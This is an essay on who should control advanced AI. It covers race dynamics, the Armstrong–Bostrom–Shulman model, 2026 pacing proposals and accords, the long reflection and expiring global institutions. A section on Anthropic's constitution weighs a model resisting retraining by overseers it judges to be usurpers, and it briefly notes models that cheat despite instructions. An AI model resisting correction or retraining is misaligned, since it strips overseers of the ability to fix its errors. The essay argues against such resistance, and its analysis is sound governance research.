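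Other people think a future without recognisably human values would be empty of what they care about, even if its inhabitants reflected deeply on morality and did nothing cruel. The best-known argument for this view is Yudkowsky's, that value is fragile. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about how much a distant future could change before it counted as empty. One said that a caveman might pity modern people for having no caves or campfires, until he learned that houses are warmer. Another replied that a mind running on a computer would differ from modern people far more than modern people differ from cavemen, so there is little reason to expect its deepest wishes to stay the same.

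Even if the future needs human values, whoever is in charge of it might not need to be human. An AI system that had inherited those values could qualify, and Carlsmith points out that some humans, such as Stalin, presumably would not. Christiano and Greenblatt share a better reason to keep humans in charge. People who keep control now can hand the future to some other kind of mind later, but they can't take it back once they have handed it over. This is a reason for humans to decide first, even if they eventually decide to give up control.

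### Who is left out

Broad control excludes many of those it affects. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and a world government elected by every adult on Earth could double the number. The animals would be in much the same position under that government as the farmer under the official.

Digital minds, if they ever exist, might be worse off, because much safety work aims to control them. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and being endangered by them. Being corrigible does not harm a chess program, but a mind that mattered morally would seem to be dominated if people could retrain it or switch it off at will. Pettit, like Kolodny, assumes that domination matters only when natural persons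 suffer it, so his account as it stands would not protect such a mind. If the restriction to natural persons is arbitrary, humans who keep control of conscious AI would be dominating it, as they fear a guardian would dominate them.

Future generations will be able to make their own choices unless someone prevents it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any date would be dead in a little under nineteen years, so he proposed that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. Madison answered that the dead also leave improvements, which the living ought to help pay for, and that a government that kept expiring would be dangerously unstable.

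Jefferson worried about laws, but a generation with advanced technology could also design its children's wishes. Suppose parents value obedience and give their children minds that will always value it too. The children grow up free to change anything, but they never want to. They are like Hobbes's prisoner who has come to love his cell, except that other people adapted their wishes for them. A generation that fixes the values of the next gains control over the long-term future by taking it from the people who will live then. Humanity can't keep control for long unless each generation accepts that its descendants may undo what it cared about.

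### Counting results and counting self-rule

Someone who counts only results has no objection to a guardian whose choices match the ones people would make. Outside a thought experiment, though, nobody can be sure beforehand that the choices will match, so she should value human control as a way of finding and correcting mistakes. She also has no reason to care which species is in charge. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people assume a future run by unaligned AI would be almost worthless because they picture a machine that makes paperclips. If the likely systems are better than that, *m*, the value of losing human control, is higher and her case for the priority claim is weaker. She must also take seriously the claim that AI might rule better than a tyrant.

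Someone who also values self-rule can add its value, *s*, to *b*, the value of broad control. If *s* is 0.2, she would prefer a self-governed future with results worth 0.5 to a guardian's future worth 0.6, but not if its results were worth only 0.3. The effect on the priority claim depends on *k*, the share of self-rule's value that remains under a dictator. Counting self-rule adds *ks* to the value of preventing loss of control and *s* − *ks* to the value of replacing a dictator with broad control.

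| Share of self-rule's value that survives under a dictator (*k*) | Added to the gain from replacing no control with narrow control | Added to the gain from replacing narrow control with broad control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 |

Self-rule therefore strengthens the priority claim only if a dictatorship preserves more than half of self-rule's value. On Pettit's account, a secure dictatorship preserves almost none of it. The person who expected a fairly normal dictator and put the two gains at 0.4 and 0.2 would then put both at 0.4 and no longer know which to rank higher.

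If *k* is the chance that people will win their power back, it was 50% in the first of the hypothetical dictatorships above and 20% in the one that could become permanent more quickly. Self-rule makes no difference to the ranking in the first case and counts against the priority claim in the second. The claim is stronger if avoiding loss of control might lead directly to broad control. If the chance of that is 50%, *k* only has to exceed one third for self-rule to favor the claim, which it does in the first dictatorship but not in the second.

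## How protecting one aim can endanger the other

People who put human control first often argue that a contest over who will control AI makes it more likely that nobody will. Similarly, if two people wrestle for the wheel of a car on a mountain road, they can end up with nobody steering, and each would have been safer letting the other drive, even if the other drives badly.

Passengers who fear a struggle might make the opposite mistake by giving the keys to one person and promising never to interfere. They might then find that she won't take them where they want to go.

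### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about the wheel into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

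A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team would want to change if the others kept to theirs. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which helps it to the extent that it minds losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in races it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

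safety = *µ* / (enmity × number of teams).

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. With *µ* at 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team wins half the time, as it would if both took every precaution, so neither gains from the risk.

The next table gives the chance of disaster with *µ* at 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

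| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Every race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they don't know how they compare. A team that knows it is weak skips precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skips them to stay ahead.

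Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when ability matters far more than skipping precautions. With *µ* at 4, an enmity of 0.5, and teams that know only their own ability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

A team can have enmity towards a rival without hating it, if it expects a worse outcome when the rival wins. Suppose each team believes that its own victory would lead to broad control, worth 0.6 in the three-value model, and that its rival's would lead to narrow control. If a disaster is worth 0, a team's enmity is the difference in value between the two victories, divided by 0.6. Suppose also that neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. If both value narrow control at 0.4, their enmity is 0.33 and they take every precaution.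 If they value it at 0.1, their enmity is 0.83 and they accept a 40% chance of disaster. If they value it at −0.2, their enmity is above 1, which the paper doesn't consider, and each would rather have a disaster than see the other win. So believing that it matters a great deal who is in charge can help cause a loss of human control, even if the belief is true.

The model shows how a race could become dangerous, but not how dangerous the real one is. It assumes that the winner takes everything, that teams can't make binding agreements and that precautions always slow a team down. The last assumption is doubtful if customers refuse to buy AI they can't trust.

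### Caution and competition

Someone who wants to influence such a race can try to make everyone more careful or try to help the right team win. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls these the "caution" and "competition" frames. They often lead to opposite advice. People worried about haste want governments to build trust with their rivals and stop spending heavily on AI research, while those worried about who wins may want more funding for their preferred country's laboratories.

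Karnofsky ranks four ways the arrival of transformative AI could go. The worst is misaligned AI that spreads through space in pursuit of its own objectives. The next worst is a struggle between rival blocs with very advanced technology, which might end with one person permanently ruling much of the galaxy. A better outcome is for countries to negotiate in advance, for instance by agreeing on a region of space for each and a limit on how many digital people each may create. The best is for the world to postpone anything irreversible while people decide together what they want.

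This order broadly supports the priority claim, since losing control to AI ranks worst. But Karnofsky adds in a footnote that a struggle between blocs could end worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

He fears that people will overrate competition. They find it more exciting to help good guys beat bad guys than to avoid a sloppy design that would hurt everyone, and they are too sure which side is good. Speeding up a favourite laboratory can also make them rich. Misaligned AI sounds like science fiction, so a hostile country is easier to fear.

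Most of these reasons explain why people might believe in competition too readily, but they don't show that those people are wrong. A woman may enjoy supporting her own country and also be right that it should win. Overconfidence is a stronger objection. Suppose she must back one of two countries, only one of which would share power, and she has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. Her support does as much harm if she chooses wrongly as it does good if she chooses correctly. On average, she achieves only a fifth of the good she would if she were certain to be right.

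Karnofsky is "quite uncertain" which frame is more important, and he notes that a cautious person might sometimes want to hurry so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later. People who think alignment will be easy expect whoever builds advanced AI first to be able to use it, so they care more about who that is.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such a race is far too hard for anyone to win. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book, they advise world leaders to decide whether to rush towards superintelligence before discussing what anyone should do with it. They call that discussion "a trap" because it makes superintelligence look like a prize. They argue that if leaders wrongly believe the first to build it will get to choose what it does, they will join a race that kills everyone.

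Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international ban instead. People who disagree about religion, morality and politics could still support one, since hardly anyone wants all life on Earth destroyed. The two still like the idea of consulting the extrapolated wishes of all living humans, but they say it would be foolish to let a debate about this or any of their other ideas delay the ban.

In the race model, their advice would work by changing what teams expect to win. If every team believed that no precautions could make its AI obey, none would have anything to race for. But the advice has to persuade all the serious competitors. A president who thinks her scientists have an even chance of controlling superintelligence still sees a prize worth racing for, and she may suspect that people who tell her to ignore it are helping her rival.

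A ban on superintelligence would also raise the question of who decides, though on a smaller scale. Somebody would have to inspect data centres, count the chips in them and decide how to respond to a country that cheats. Governments could agree that nobody should build superintelligence and still refuse to admit each other's inspectors. They wouldn't have to settle whose values should shape the galaxy, but they couldn't put off every question about power until after the ban.

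### The case for a lead by democracies

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes the risk of losing control seriously but doesn't want democracies to give up their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that AI companies must improve their systems' capabilities more slowly. But he warns that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protecting AI models better against theft.

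One argument for this position is that a democracy is more likely than a dictatorship to share what it wins. Another is that a lead gives the leader time to be careful, and the race model supports this. When everyone knows every team's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.2.

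Amodei also disputes the assumption that precautions put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when the most careful company is ahead, though he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

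Measures that widen a lead can also increase enmity. Suppose chip restrictions raise the lead from 0.4 to 0.5, but the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. There is some evidence of such resentment. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global rule-making.

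In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. This question is harder for supporters of a lead the more decisive they expect AI to be, because they have to explain how the winner would keep it under control.

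A lead held by a democracy also wouldn't give most people much control. Voters in Ohio have only a little influence over an AI company in San Francisco, and people in Kenya have much less. Karnofsky asks which governments are least likely to use advanced technology to entrench one group's power, and admits that he can't name any he feels great about. The case for a democratic lead is therefore strongest as a claim about which outcomes to avoid, and explains much less about how the winners would share power with everyone else.

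### Safer from AI, less safe from people

The simplest way to end a race is to merge the teams. In the table, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50% when enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's ability. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. They also suggest that teams should sometimes keep secret what they know about their own abilities, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

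But their model doesn't include anyone outside the race. It scores a successful AI the same whether its owners use it to cure diseases or to abolish elections. A project with no competitors could take every precaution against losing control of its AI, but its directors would have exclusive access to the most powerful technology in the world. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that exclusive access could let a small group stage a coup.

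Secrecy makes it harder for other people to notice what a project's leaders are doing. The United States built the atomic bomb in a secret national project, and Harry Truman knew very little about it even as vice-president. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave him a full briefing on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after Truman became president. The officials in charge did tell him, and he took command. The leaders of a project that built AI able to replace soldiers and officials would have more reason to keep quiet and would need a president less.

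Governments could reduce this danger by changing what they keep secret. A country might hide its methods for training AI but publish the names of the people who can give the system orders, the limits on those orders, and the procedure for dismissing anyone who exceeds those limits. This would help rivals less than publishing the methods would, and it would give courts and legislators something to check.

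### When the overseer is the usurper

Making AI obedient creates a similar problem. A system that always accepts correction can't make its own mistakes permanent, but it will serve whoever has the power to correct it. A system that refuses bad orders can stop a dictator, much as Soviet special forces helped to stop the 1991 coup by refusing orders, but people then depend on the system's judgement of which orders are bad.

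Anthropic tries to combine the two aims in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its AI to think and behave and is used in training. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, retrain or stop it. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a usurper's human helpers could refuse. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold the person seeking power to account, and whether that person is acting openly.

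These requests are usually compatible, because it is possible to refuse to do something without preventing people from correcting the refusal. For example, a conscientious objector refuses to fire his rifle but doesn't shoot the officer who comes to arrest him.

The difficult case is a coup led by the people in charge of the AI. Suppose three executives take over an AI company and order its model to plan the arrest of the country's judges. The model refuses, so they tell their engineers to retrain it until it agrees. Anthropic wants Claude to withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that the people in charge of it are guilty of extreme misconduct. Even then, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to deceive them, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining. If the engineers cooperate, the executives may eventually get an obedient model.

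The refusal still helps, because it slows the executives down and forces them to involve more people. One of the engineers might object or call a journalist. But if the executives can do the retraining themselves, or already have another AI system that will do it, the refusal may only delay the coup.

Letting a model resist retraining whenever it thinks its overseers are usurpers could lead it to resist mostly legitimate overseers. Suppose, for illustration, that usurpers give 1,000 out of every million retraining orders. The model recognises 99% of these, but it also mistakes 1% of legitimate orders for usurpers' orders. It would then resist 990 orders from usurpers and 9,990 from legitimate overseers, so about ten in eleven of its refusals would be mistakes. Anyone who wanted to free a dangerous model from supervision could also show it forged evidence that its overseers were criminals.

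An AI that mistakenly refuses an order usually leaves a task undone, whereas one that mistakenly resists retraining could leave a faulty system that nobody can correct. An order to arrest judges is also much stronger evidence of a coup than an order to retrain the model. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to want an AI that refuses to help with a coup but doesn't resist retraining. People would then have to remove a usurper themselves. This arrangement works well in a society with independent courts, loyal engineers and a free press, but poorly in one where AI has already replaced the people who might have stepped in.

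Some usurpers take power gradually, without ever giving an order as plain as arresting the judges. A president might win a fair election, appoint friendly judges, and ask them to approve a longer term because of an emergency, with a legal justification for every step. If the model refuses too early, a machine is overruling an elected leader, but by the time the courts have lost their independence, it may be too late for anyone to act on its refusal.

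A model might also describe the constitution correctly and still break it, as other models have done with instructions not to cheat. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-purpose models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government planning to replace its soldiers would probably ask for a specialised model.

### Counting the side effects

The three-value model can take account of side effects. Suppose some work on who decides moves a probability *d* from narrow to broad control but pushes *e* into loss of control. Let *h* be the average value of the futures that humans would control, and suppose that the lost probability comes evenly from all of them. The work is worth doing only if

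*d*(*b* − *n*) > *e*(*h* − *m*).

As before, *b* is 0.6 and *m* is 0. If narrow control is worth 0.1 and the two kinds of human control are equally likely, *h* is 0.35. Work that moves two percentage points of probability from narrow to broad control then gains 0.01. This gain outweighs the harm if the work adds less than about 2.9 percentage points to the chance of losing control.

| Value of narrow control (*n*) | Average value of human-controlled futures (*h*) | Largest acceptable rise in the chance of losing control, for *d* = 0.02 |
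|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 points |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.9 points |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 8 points |

The person who expects a fairly mild dictator can accept only a tenth as much extra risk as the person who expects a cruel one. They could agree completely about a policy's side effects and still disagree about whether to adopt it.

The race model suggests that a contest could easily exceed the middle limit. With five teams that don't know anyone's ability, even their own, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the risk of disaster from 60% to almost 64%. But with two teams that each know their own ability, the same change adds about 1.4 points. A campaign that added this smaller risk while moving two points from narrow to broad control would still be worthwhile by the middle row's figures.

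These calculations apply to a campaign that helps one side by making the others more afraid. Other efforts to influence who decides could reduce the risk of losing control. Suppose two teams make a reliable agreement that the winner must share power, which raises the value each places on the other's victory from 0.1 to 0.5 and lowers their enmity from 0.83 to 0.17. If neither team knows its own or the other's ability, both would now take every precaution instead of accepting a 40% chance of disaster. Such an agreement would be hard to make reliable, because the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

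The same calculation applies in reverse to a merged national project. If the merger moves two points from broad to narrow control, it has to prevent about 2.9 points of loss of control to break even. If the directors would control all the futures saved this way, each is worth only 0.1, so the project has to prevent 10 points.

### The contest in 2026

In 2026 many of the competitors publicly agreed that the race was dangerous. On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They soon numbered more than 1,300 and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According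 to Fortune (2026), Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment also signed.

The letter asked for the means to slow down if necessary, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories turned to the government because no company could risk slowing down alone. This is close to the race model's account of the problem. If all the companies slow down together, none has to give up its place in the race.

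Amodei followed in September with a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. His November essay outlines legislation that would also require risk assessments and audits, and impose speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

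Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a few companies racing for customers and investors could produce the worst outcomes. But he points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could make AI safer and also protect their position, so it matters that people outside the companies can change its terms. Giving outsiders access similar to employees' would partly address this, because they could check more than what a company chose to publish.

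The US government was more interested in winning. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned instead that humans could lose control of AI and that one person or company could gain too much power. Both of Karnofsky's frames had powerful supporters.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced models. The companies and officials set deadlines for it at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal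 team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

These measures mainly concern whether a company can control its own models. For example, the companies agreed to announce how they would prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor checking for that might never ask whether a model would help its owner or the president seize power. The government's aims are mixed too. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that Trump told his new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead.

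The US and China made some progress on human control while continuing to compete. At a summit in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests the channel might be used, for example, if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

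They went a little further at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's official account was more general. The state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

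This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that rivals can agree to keep AI from taking over without first agreeing about who should lead. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. But that may be why it was possible, since neither country had to slow down. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. During the same trip, Trump rejected any global regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's report on his speech in Shenzhen.

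A promise of human involvement is also easy to keep in name only. An officer who approves an AI system's plan in two seconds is involved in the decision, but the system has in effect made it. A dictator who personally commands an army of drones would fully keep the promise. At the start of their meeting, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge", their countries would never have a problem, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

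The think tank IFP has proposed a more demanding use for the dialogue, in which the two governments would write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and prepare ways to verify that each side follows them. Verification would make slowing down less risky for either country, because each could see whether the other was doing the same. But it would also reveal how far ahead the leader was, and in the race model that knowledge makes a contest more dangerous unless the rivals have agreed to stop racing.

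## Arrangements meant to keep choices open and shared

If one arrangement could keep humans in control and spread that control among many people, nobody would have to rank the two aims. In the three-value model, it would make broad control more likely and both of the worse outcomes less likely. Philosophers have proposed several such arrangements, most of which postpone irreversible decisions until more people have had time to think and take part.

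### The long reflection

The best-known proposal is the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity debates its goals before taking irreversible steps. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described it in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, as the middle of three phases. Humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe, then works out what the best future would be, and only then builds it. Ord puts safety first because later generations can still debate the ideal world if this one avoids catastrophe.

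The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long the debate should last, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. In a 2018 interview quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on the question for 10,000 years. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

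Ordinary life would carry on during this period. Ord's *The Precipice* compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else. AI could supply arguments, but MacAskill wants people to make the moral judgements, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

The debate would have to be much better than today's politics. Ord wants conclusions that people would still accept in a thousand years, not just a truce between today's factions. If people's values never converge, he would settle for the best compromise they can reach. He finds it encouraging that philosophers and writers can already discuss the ideal future fairly calmly, though he expects a fiercer contest once people realise they could build it.

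Somebody would also have to stop people from acting early. One reader asked MichaelA how this could work without a totalitarian world government. He replied that only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes need stopping, and that a civilisation safe enough to begin the long reflection would probably have found ways to stop them. This is only partly reassuring, because inspectors who can find a laboratory making plague germs may be unable to stop a company from launching a ship to another star, and people may not agree that they should.

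### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that irreversible change usually comes from many small choices rather than one big decision. For example, families bought cars and towns built roads until the world's cities had been rebuilt around the car. Nobody voted for this, and within decades it would have been very expensive to reverse. To prevent this kind of change for centuries, an authority would have to supervise ordinary life as well as missile bases and laboratories. Hanson thinks such an authority would deserve to be called a world government.

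An institution meant to prevent lock-in might also cause it by never giving up power. People raised in a static world could come to think it ideal, and if ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

Defenders reply that people could still make changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as reversing them is possible in principle. Hanson answers that almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. The authority would therefore have to decide when a change is too hard to reverse, which gives it a great deal of discretion. Others point out that people lived for thousands of years with very little change, so a slow world need not feel unnatural. But those societies couldn't change quickly, so nobody had to hold them back.

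A more modest proposal is to pause only the most dangerous technology, for decades rather than millennia. This answers much of Hanson's objection, because inspectors could focus on one industry and many of the people who agreed to the pause would live to see it end. But it would give people much less time to decide what they want.

The order of the phases is another problem. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, points out that removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government or a single state with all the nuclear weapons. Humanity would have to make that choice before the reflection began, even though the reflection is meant for such choices. Stocker also doubts that a pause would hold. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains the most, each group has a reason to leave early, especially if it expects others to do the same.

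A pause might even make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that false beliefs lead to losses in war and commerce, and that people in a society without growth would compete for shares of a fixed total, using moral arguments as weapons. It also finds a conflict in MacAskill's version. He wants fairly free migration because migrants provide evidence about which societies are better, but he also suggests that limits on population could stop any country from dominating the rest. A country that attracted enough migrants would have to close its borders just when the evidence in its favour was strongest.

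A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* similarly asks whether anyone knows how to deliberate well without rivals, since the habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest or the fear of it. But *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad, so they need a long time to improve before building very powerful technology. Both could be right, in which case people need the time but may not use it well.

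### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future. Forethought treats the long reflection as one possible version of it. MacAskill thinks a society can prepare for the future without knowing exactly what it is aiming for, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help.

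His provisional list of what it would need includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. People would also need to keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and hold debates that better arguments tend to win. These structures must also be hard to overturn. Viatopia therefore needs protectors too, though the list doesn't specify who they would be.

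MacAskill compared the idea to the US Constitutional Convention when he spoke to Wiblin in February 2026. The aim is to set a procedure for making decisions that allows experiments, without setting the result. The convention also shows how hard it is to separate the procedure from the result. Its delegates created an amendment procedure in 1787 but barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

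### Proposals for the next few decades

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests practical ways to keep options open and warns that many of his ideas may be mistaken or even harmful.

One arrangement is to prevent autocracy after advanced AI arrives. Governments could require military AI to come from several suppliers, have more than one branch of government oversee it, and make sure ordinary citizens have excellent AI advisers. People living under existing autocracies could get communication tools that are hard to censor. These measures are mainly meant to share control. They could fail if democracies used the danger of foreign autocrats as a reason to race ahead, and then became autocratic themselves once they no longer needed their citizens' labour.

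MacAskill also wants to delay the large-scale use of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow every rival without going to war. Delay would keep open the choice of how to use space and stop one country from making it for everyone. An agreement might be easier to sign today if it took effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of the Earth's. But the relevant governments don't take the subject seriously yet, and by the time they do, somebody may be close to claiming the resources. MacAskill thinks the likely default is "seizers keepers", where whoever seizes the resources keeps them. A treaty would also need someone able to stop a launch, because a ship on its way to another star may be impossible to recall.

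Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would help with almost every other problem, because people would have more time to react. If an economy doubled every six months, it would be about a thousand times larger after five years, roughly the length of one parliament. Governments could limit how many chips or power stations anyone builds each year, or require humans to supervise work done by robots. These measures mostly help keep humans in control.

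These arrangements could fail because the parties feel pressure to race, and because better software is much harder to detect than a new power station. MacAskill thinks leaders who already hold power have good reason to cooperate, since very rapid change could remove them from it. He also suggests that the United States might persuade China to let it go first by credibly promising to share the benefits. But a plan with one leader gives that leader enormous power, so he favours versions that divide the power between several companies or a coalition of democracies.

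The remaining proposal is to give new global institutions an expiry date. This could keep choices both open and shared, because an institution that is useful now would need approval to continue past that date.

### A global body with an expiry date

Suppose fifty countries sign a twenty-year treaty creating an agency to run the world's largest AI data centres. The agency's inspectors keep any country from building a dangerous system in secret, and its own AI designs medicines for everyone. As the treaty nears its end, the director says the world is still too dangerous to manage without the agency.

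Any seventeen countries can close the agency if renewing it takes a two-thirds vote of the members, or keep it open if closing it takes a two-thirds vote. Requiring a vote to renew it protects people better from a permanent ruler, but it also lets a minority threaten to bring back the race unless it gets what it wants.

The UN Security Council has a similar problem, because any of its five permanent members can veto the renewal of a peacekeeping force. In 1999, a month after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed the renewal of the force in Macedonia, saying it was no longer needed.

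Members can also vote to remove the expiry date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for twenty-five years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That may well have been wise, but it made a temporary arrangement permanent by lawful means. If there were a 5% chance at each renewal that members would make the data-centre agency permanent, the chance that they would do so within ten renewals, or two centuries, would be about 40%.

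If the members refuse to renew the treaty, the agency still has the data centres, the staff and the best AI in the world. Thomas Jefferson wrote that enforcing a law after its term would be "an act of force and not of right", but the director may have that force. The founders would need to prepare for this from the start. They could put the data centres in different countries, each able to cut off the electricity, and fund the agency for only one year at a time. They could also train the agency's AI to stop taking the director's orders when the treaty ends, though this works only if the director can't retrain it alone.

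A twenty-year term might also be too long. If AI made research ten times faster, the members would first vote on renewal after two centuries' worth of discoveries, when they might have no leverage left over the agency. Forethought suggests that a term could instead end after a certain amount of computation, so that it would end sooner if AI systems did more computing.

The most encouraging precedent is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network. It began in 1964 under interim agreements, which made it easier for other countries to join a project led by the United States. Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969, and the terms took effect in 1973. They capped any member's share of the votes at 40%, when Comsat, the American member, had started with about 61%. But the United States needed its partners, because a call from New York to Paris required a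 ground station in France, and a body that controlled superintelligence might not need any partners.

### Whether mass deliberation works

Keeping options open is of little use if people can't make good decisions together. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together randomly chosen members of the public to study an issue, provide some evidence that they can. In 2017, 64% of those voting in Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens supported allowing abortion for any reason. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate assembly of 150 citizens had less influence. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unaltered, but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

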